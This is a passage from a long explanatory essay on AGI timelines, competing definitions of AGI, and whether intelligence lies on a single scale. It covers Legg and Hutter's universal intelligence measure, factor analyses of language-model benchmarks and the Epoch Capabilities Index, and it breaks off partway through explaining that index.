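# AGI timelines, the single scale of intelligence, and the case that pattern recognition is not enough

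## What an AGI timeline predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence (AI) about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, given as a date or as a probability for each year. AI companies, survey researchers, prediction markets and individual analysts publish them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved in five years from around mid-century towards the near term.

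### Narrow and general AI

The word "general" in AGI began as a complaint that much of AI research in the 1990s went into systems that did one thing well, which researchers now call narrow AI. The policy analyst Helen Toner gives the examples of recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. The most famous narrow system was Deep Blue, a chess program running on a purpose-built IBM computer, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This type of program searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the position at the end of each sequence and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

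Until then, chess had been treated as close to a measure of intelligence in both people and computers, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains why the measure failed. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, had observed that people who play chess plan, search, remember and learn, and early researchers assumed that a winning machine would need those abilities too. People can apply general abilities to chess, but researchers were able to build a winning machine without them, and that work carried over only to similar board games.

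*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that some of the narrow work, including game playing, later helped the whole field.

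Today's arguments about dates mostly concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train it on an enormous body of text by having it guess each next word or word fragment. After every guess, a procedure adjusts the values to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Where a computer can check the result, as with code that must pass a set of tests, they use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. As Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. To turn the model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, engineers wrap it in software that carries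 out the commands it writes, such as opening a page or editing a file, then returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its tools, though they concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on what engineers have built around it.

Part of the recent progress in AI comes from scaling, which means improving a system by adding computing power, data or size while keeping the same basic method. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four drivers of progress, all still working: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better agent software. Researchers track the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems.

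By late 2026 these methods had produced agents that can do long stretches of skilled technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the company's current model as its most capable for technical work and lists coding, finance and the sciences as its strengths. In July, Wiblin had already reported that the best systems often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

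### Definitions of AGI

Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. One family of definitions compares a system with a person's mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, and visual and auditory processing, but leaves out motor skills. The definition is explicitly of human-level AI and is not meant to predict automation. Under it, AGI arrives when a system passes a long battery of tests, many of them easy for people, whether or not any business has a use for the system.

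OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI differently in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to operate them, but the definition leaves open what counts as "most" work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

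Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems for which nobody designed or trained it. He emphasizes learning because, as the chess example shows, a developer can always achieve high performance on a known task with enough engineering or practice data, and that performance is little evidence of how the system will do on the next task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and objects to using humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

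A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. An agent trained separately, at great expense, for each of several thousand occupations might outperform people at most paid work and still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard. A system that passes every test Hendrycks and colleagues set might be too slow or too expensive to employ. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the shared term gives an illusion of consensus. This seems fair for forecasts, because two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may be predicting different things, and the choice of definition also changes the predicted date.

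Forecasters who share a definition of AGI can still be predicting different moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

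### The forms a forecast takes

Many published timelines give a median year, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A survey's headline figure summarises the whole group's answers. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060.

A median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, so more careful forecasts give probabilities for several years. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than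 five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Because of the "supposing", these forecasts have to be multiplied by the 80% to get the plain probability of AGI by a given year, which is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These numbers are rough, because the figures are medians of separate answers. The plain probability therefore reaches one half somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and a headline reading "experts expect AGI in 2050" would give a date several years too early.

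Other forecasters extrapolate the growth of something measurable to work out when it will cross a threshold. The favourite quantity of recent years is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a human professional's time, that an AI system completes with a given rate of success. If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, it will reach a target T after D × log₂(T/H) months. In May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, at 80% success, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Wiblin gives a recent doubling time of four months for the horizon at 50% success. If the stricter measure grows at the same pace, it will reach eight hours after 4 × log₂(8/3.1) months, or about five and a half. Yet that same spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success in 2030, and the median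 superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) predicted 2028.

A gap that wide shows how much an extrapolation depends on its assumptions. The growth rate has to hold, and the measured tasks have to represent the work that matters. METR's tasks are cleanly specified software problems, which are close to the most favourable kind for current AI. The result also depends on which trend is extrapolated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several simple extrapolations to estimate when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. The estimates ranged from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Considering these alongside other evidence, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

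Lifland and colleagues at least say what they expect to happen, but many timelines don't specify this. Suppose a forecaster announces a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and says nothing more. This is a pure AGI timeline, a label coined here for a forecast of general intelligence that names no particular abilities, tasks or effects. Suppose another forecaster gives a 50% chance that by 2034 an AI agent will prepare a mid-sized firm's annual accounts, from raw invoices to a clean audit, with no human help. Whether or not that forecast is reasonable, an accountant could check in 2034 whether an agent had done this.

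The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) belongs to an annual series whose authors grade their own forecasts a year later. One prediction is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The first can be checked against data, but a grader will have to decide what the second meant.

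### Amount or kind

A pure timeline is vague, but its author could fix that by adding a definition. It is harder to say what the author must believe about intelligence for a bare date to make sense, and in particular whether a single date presupposes a single scale. If intelligence is one quantity that rises past the human level, one can try to predict when it will do so. If reasoning, memory, learning and other abilities reach human level in different years, someone has to choose which year counts or give a rule for combining them.

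People also disagree about what separates present systems from general intelligence. Some critics hold that LLMs, however large, only do pattern recognition, meaning that they respond to new inputs by their statistical resemblance to past examples. These critics think general intelligence requires something more, but disagree about whether that is learning from experience, reasoning with concepts, acting on goals of one's own or cooperating with others. Others think the difference is only one of degree, and that scaling up present systems will close it.

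A forecaster who extrapolates an AGI timeline from benchmark scores is assuming that the scores measure the distance left. The best system on a benchmark might score 40% one year, 60% the next and 80% the year after. If AGI only requires more of the ability being tested, 100% the following year is a reasonable guess and might well mean AGI. If general intelligence also needs an ability that the benchmark does not test, a system can make real, measurable gains and reach 100% while still lacking that ability entirely. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell calls it a fallacy to assume a continuum from narrow to general intelligence, and repeats a comparison that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from his brother Stuart, an engineer. Stuart said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

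The comparison with climbing a tree assumes that current methods cannot lead to AGI, so it is not evidence for that claim. Training on one narrow task, predicting text, has produced systems with far broader abilities than Deep Blue, which is a reason to be cautious about ruling methods out. Even if an ability is missing, AGI may not be far off, because somebody might supply it next year. But the date would then depend on when that invention comes, and a curve fitted to past scores is a poor guide to that.

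## What it means to call intelligence one-dimensional

Giving only a date for AGI makes most sense if minds differ mainly in how much intelligence they have. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, and later matches the combined intellect of all humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the assumption behind such accounts the linear model of intelligence. On this model, every mind falls, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent.

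"Linear" here describes the ranking of intelligences, not the speed of progress. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on the linear model. A graph of the explosion plots intelligence against time, which is possible only if intelligences can be put in order.

### Four claims

People who call intelligence one-dimensional may mean any of four things:

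- The ranking claim: of any two minds, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent.
- The correlation claim: within some group of people or systems, those that do better on one test tend to do better on others.
- The common-cause claim: a single capacity inside each person or system produces that correlation.
- The index claim: somebody can choose weights for several test scores, add the scores up, and get a number that is useful for some purpose.

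The linear model is the ranking claim. The index claim, that different abilities can be combined into one score, is much easier to defend. The decathlon's points table combines results from ten events into one total, and it works well for awarding medals whether or not athletes have a single quantity of athleticism. Any index ranks everyone, but different weights may produce a different ranking, and the linear model requires an order that doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

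A correlation doesn't establish that order either. If scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a strong correlation of 0.7, the chance that two people picked at random rank in opposite orders on the two tests is arccos(0.7)/π, or about 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is still 14%. Ranking those pairs requires deciding which test matters more.

We can't tell from a correlation alone what causes it. The richest AI companies can afford the best training data for both mathematics and translation, so their models might lead on both even if the two skills had nothing in common inside the model. It is safer to infer a correlation from a shared capacity, because scores on tests that draw on the same capacity will usually correlate. A psychologist could then rank people by how much of that capacity they have, but this would be a ranking of intelligence as a whole only if nothing else mattered.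 A person with more of the capacity might still be worse at finding the way home. Even unrelated abilities could be combined into a complete ranking, though, if everybody had reason to accept one set of weights for them.

Correlations between abilities also may not hold outside the group in which researchers measured them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report wide agreement among psychologists that standard intelligence tests, properly used, all measure roughly the same thing in people and predict academic performance well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that language models can now beat the human average on IQ tests, and that this plainly doesn't establish human-level AGI. Skill at IQ puzzles may go along with wider abilities in people, but a machine could have that skill without the other abilities.

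Even a perfect ranking leaves out distances. The finishing order of a race, for example, doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. IQ scores give distances only relative to other people, because test makers fit raw results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal only in that each is one standard deviation of the human population. Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of score for machines because it depends on a comparison group, which would change whenever the technology improved.

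The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially requires a scale that measures the distances between models as well as their order. This is a stronger requirement than the one Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention. The claim that a machine has passed the human level requires only the order. Suppose one model comes out each year and the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so intelligence doubles annually. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The models are in the same order, but progress is now steady. Unless there is some reason to prefer one set of scores, "exponential" describes only the units. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) ran into this problem when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of a hierarchy takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms,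 so the levels arrive linearly.

### One number for every possible mind

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the measure that Marcus Hutter devised with Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

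Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It takes in each action and returns an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
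- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Unequal weights are unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight in a finite total.

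Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward a preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, and an answer of 58 would lose a mark even though a polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter's formula also rewards this preference, on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

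The measure ranks some easy cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets nearly full reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation, then takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The basic learner ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, so they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. A scale can therefore be perfectly general even if nobody knows where the human level lies on it.

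No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit and that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. A tester could estimate the score by generating random environments and averaging an agent's results.

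A deeper difficulty is that K(μ) has no value until someone specifies the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It has to be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many of these, and they differ somewhat as programming languages do. The shortest description of a chess environment is one word in a language with a built-in command for chess, but it might take pages in another. Choosing the first language gives chess a far larger weight. So the formula produces one number for each agent only after someone has chosen a machine, and that choice determines how much each environment counts.

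Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching reference machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters for some purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

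Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a given set of weights, and so gets the top score under those weights. Their argument uses an environment that gives no reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. A different reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and spread the remaining 0.1% over all the others. Under these new weights, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however badly it does in the other environments.

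The choice of reference machine can also raise an agent's score. Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that intelligence on this measure is entirely subjective.

A defender of the measure can answer that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting each machine according to how easily the others can simulate it, but the calculation turned out to have no stable answer.

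The proof therefore rules out a ranking of all agents that is independent of the weights. It is much weaker evidence that sensible weights would disagree about the systems people care about. Legg and Hutter had found that the order of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural choice of machine they used. A universe rigged so that everything depends on the opening move is no reason to doubt that the basic learner is more general than Deep Blue.

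### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter and arrive at the opposite conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
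3. There is no uniquely correct way to divide these into kinds or to decide how much each kind counts.
4. Across different sorts of mind, abilities correlate too weakly for the choice not to matter.
5. So there is no non-arbitrary way to reduce general intelligence to a single scale.

They imagine someone trying anyway. This person lists every type of cognitive task, assigns each a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. Under this scheme, Model X, the system scores 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

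The definition and the variety of tasks are fairly uncontroversial. Humans read slowly, have little working memory and can't detect electrical fields in water, but they are good at seeing. Vision is a useful test of the claim about weights. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to build machines that could do it. Yet it isn't obvious that this ability belongs in the same total as verbal puzzles. A total without it would omit a large part of what human brains do, but including it means deciding how much weight to give it relative to the puzzles.

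Legg and Hutter thought that simplicity could settle the weights without any appeal to human taste, but the weights depend on the reference machine, which someone has to choose. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge that the weights are arbitrary. However, a hospital that wants a system to read scans and draft letters has good reasons for weighting those two abilities heavily, so its index isn't arbitrary for the hospital. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they describe general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They object to a scale that holds for all purposes, so their argument counts against the ranking claim but not the index claim.

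The premise about correlations is the weakest part of the argument. For people, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that humans have several fairly specific intellectual abilities and no all-purpose one. His view is hard to reconcile with the agreement among psychologists that Legg and Hutter describe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is stronger for animals, many of which are very good at what their way of life requires and poor at much else. For AI systems, the premise is a statistical claim that researchers can check against test scores.

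Chilson and Schwitzgebel built their case on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses "savant systems" to mean AI that far exceeds people in some ways and falls well short in others. Her main example is chatbots, which can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make up facts and tell users what they already believe. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a system whose cognitive behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a normal human. To become one, a chatbot would need to lose its superhuman skills as well as its defects, and she sees no reason for designers to remove those skills just to meet a definition. AI might therefore become superintelligent, surpassing people in every respect, without ever being strict AGI, in which case no humanlike machine would appear first as an early warning.

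This is a good objection to one picture of progress, but as Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, it doesn't refute the linear model. Every hiker who reaches a summit has passed the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the same path. Likewise, if intelligence has a single scale, a savant system that rises past the human level must at some point equal a human overall, with strengths that make up for its weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model because they deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They would drop the progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, and they call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us.

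Their argument challenges some sceptics about AI as well as enthusiasts. Critics of image classifiers, programs that label the contents of pictures, have long collected absurd mistakes, often by altering images in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence had a single scale, one mistake that no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to place a classifier far below us. If there is no single scale, the mistake reveals a blind spot. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to real features that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence.

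The sceptic's inference needs both a single scale and a fixed order of difficulty, so that anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. School arithmetic roughly fits this pattern, but even the student with the best average in the class can fail an easy question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such errors prove little on their own, and a system that failed every variant of a simple task would give much better evidence of a missing ability. They apply the same rule to success, so a high IQ score doesn't prove broad competence.

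### Machines larger than people

Kelly had drawn a bolder conclusion from similar premises in 2017. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No scientific ranking of this kind exists, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly inferred that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that superhuman AI is a kind of myth.

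*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on April Fools' Day that year, parodies the same sort of reasoning by using it to argue that no machine will ever be larger than a person. The paper claims that "human-level largeness" is undefined because there are infinitely many possible measures, such as height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and people who worry about supersized machines have never said which they mean. It argues that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, and a footnote admits that lamp posts already exceed human size in a narrow dimension.

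The joke is a good objection to Kelly. Size has no single correct measure, yet container ships are larger than people, so the lack of a single measure doesn't make "larger than" meaningless. The joke is less clearly a good objection to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that there is one scale for all minds but not that one mind can surpass another.

Size is also unusual in that its different measures tend to rise together. Doubling a statue's height while keeping its shape and material the same multiplies its volume and weight by eight. Most ordinary objects are similar enough in shape and density that height, volume and weight rank them the same way, at least when the difference in size is big. Where shape and density vary a lot, the rankings differ. A hot-air balloon is taller than a car and takes up far more room, but it weighs less without the air inside, so which is larger depends on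 why we are asking. The comparison with size supports a single scale of intelligence only if abilities rise together too.

Consider three imaginary AI systems and the percentage of tasks each completes on tests of three abilities:

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 85 |

Someone who weights the three abilities equally gives A an average of 60 and B an average of 70, so B ranks as more intelligent. Someone else regards reasoning as the core of intelligence and gives it 60% of the weight and each of the others 20%. A then scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 72 and B scores 66, so A ranks higher. Neither person has made a mistake. If memory and vision share the remaining weight equally, A ranks above B whenever reasoning gets more than half of the total weight.

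The order can flip even if everyone agrees on the weights. Suppose the testers swap the vision test for an easier one, on which A scores 85 and B scores 95. B is still better at vision, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 10, and with equal weights A now leads by about 78 to 75. Adding up scores treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another, so the result depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

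System C avoids these problems because it comes first on every test. Its lead over B, for example, is 35 times the weight of reasoning, plus 10 times the weight of memory, plus 5 times the weight of vision, which is positive as long as the weights are. An easier vision test would not change C's overall rank either, provided that C still came first on it. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, makes the same point with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better at it than the author because each is far better at every one of those skills.

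Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, uses this kind of comparison to define adaptability. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. This definition uses no weights, but it gives only a partial ranking. C ranks above both A and B, but A and B can't be ranked against each other.

Kelly didn't expect anything to surpass humans the way C surpasses A and B. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so no single entity will do everything better than we do. But trade-offs are strictest when the budget is fixed. A phone bought today is faster than a desktop computer from 1997 and has more memory and storage, because better components let its makers improve all three.

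A mind may also not need to lead on every ability to count as smarter than another. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees. An index could rank chimpanzees higher only by giving short-term memory nearly all the weight, and few people would find that index as plausible as the alternatives. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such comparisons, granting that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. If all the plausible weightings agree, we can still make the comparison even though none of them is uniquely correct.

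How often two systems rank in the same order on different abilities depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated. If two systems are compared on ten independent abilities, each equally likely to favour either system, the chance that one system leads on all ten is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. If scores instead follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 2 in 11.

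## Whether AI abilities rise together

Psychologists have measured the correlations between human abilities for more than a century. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The correlations are high, often higher than in people, but it is much less clear that a single ability produces them.

### The general factor in people

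In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

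Spearman proposed that one quantity, g, lay behind all these correlations. Psychologists now call it the general factor, a statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts its usual share at 40% to 60%. The general factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95.

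Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested processing speed or the efficiency of the brain. On these views g is a common cause, something inside each person that raises all their scores. Other psychologists accept the statistics but regard g as a summary of the scores, much as a price index summarizes the prices of bread and rent without causing them to rise.

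Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help each other grow. Reading teaches new words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

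The same dispute matters for AGI timelines. If a general factor is only a summary of separate abilities, it tracks them only as long as whatever keeps them correlated persists.

### Principal component analysis

The usual way to look for a general factor in AI is principal component analysis. It starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and goes as follows:

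1. Rescale every column to have the same average and the same spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more scattered.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, find the one that varies most. This is the second component. Continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.
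4. Divide the variance of each component, known as its eigenvalue, by the total variance. The result is that component's share.

If every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For ten benchmarks, that is 10% if they are unrelated, 55% at a correlation of 0.5 and 91% at 0.9. A big first component therefore mostly restates that the average correlation is high, and adds no evidence about why the benchmarks correlate.

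Even a table of random numbers has a largest component. Researchers therefore use a check called parallel analysis, in which they run the same calculation on many random tables of the same size and keep only the components that explain more variance than nearly all of their random counterparts. *One Capability or Many* (2026) applied this check to a recent set of leading models. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, compared with a threshold of 1.79 from the random data, and accounted for 79.4% of the variance. No other component passed the check.

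Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but allows each test some variation of its own. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis does not allow this. If one benchmark's odd answer format causes certain models to make errors, the components include those errors as though they reflected ability.

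### Results for language models

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

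Both figures are higher than those found in people, but the tests were less varied than a good human battery. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Two of those nine, on European and American history, correlated at 0.97, so they were nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. The general factor alone also fitted the scores poorly, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

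Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier found three factors when they analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They labelled the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor because there were so few models. The three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. Psychologists describe human abilities in much the same way, with g at the top and several broad abilities beneath it.

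Later studies have mostly found one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

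*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a model in which each benchmark measures a separate ability and none of them correlate, and calls it the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. These results rule out that model. Still, at a correlation of about 0.7, two AI models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on two tests about a quarter of the time, as two people would.

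### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to justify putting all models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combined 39 benchmarks at its launch and 41 by mid-2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- score(m, b) is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1.
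- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores climb as capability increases.

Ho and colleagues fixed the units by giving WinoGrande, an old test of ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 3% and 65%. The same gain in capability would therefore raise the score by 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the imaginary benchmark.

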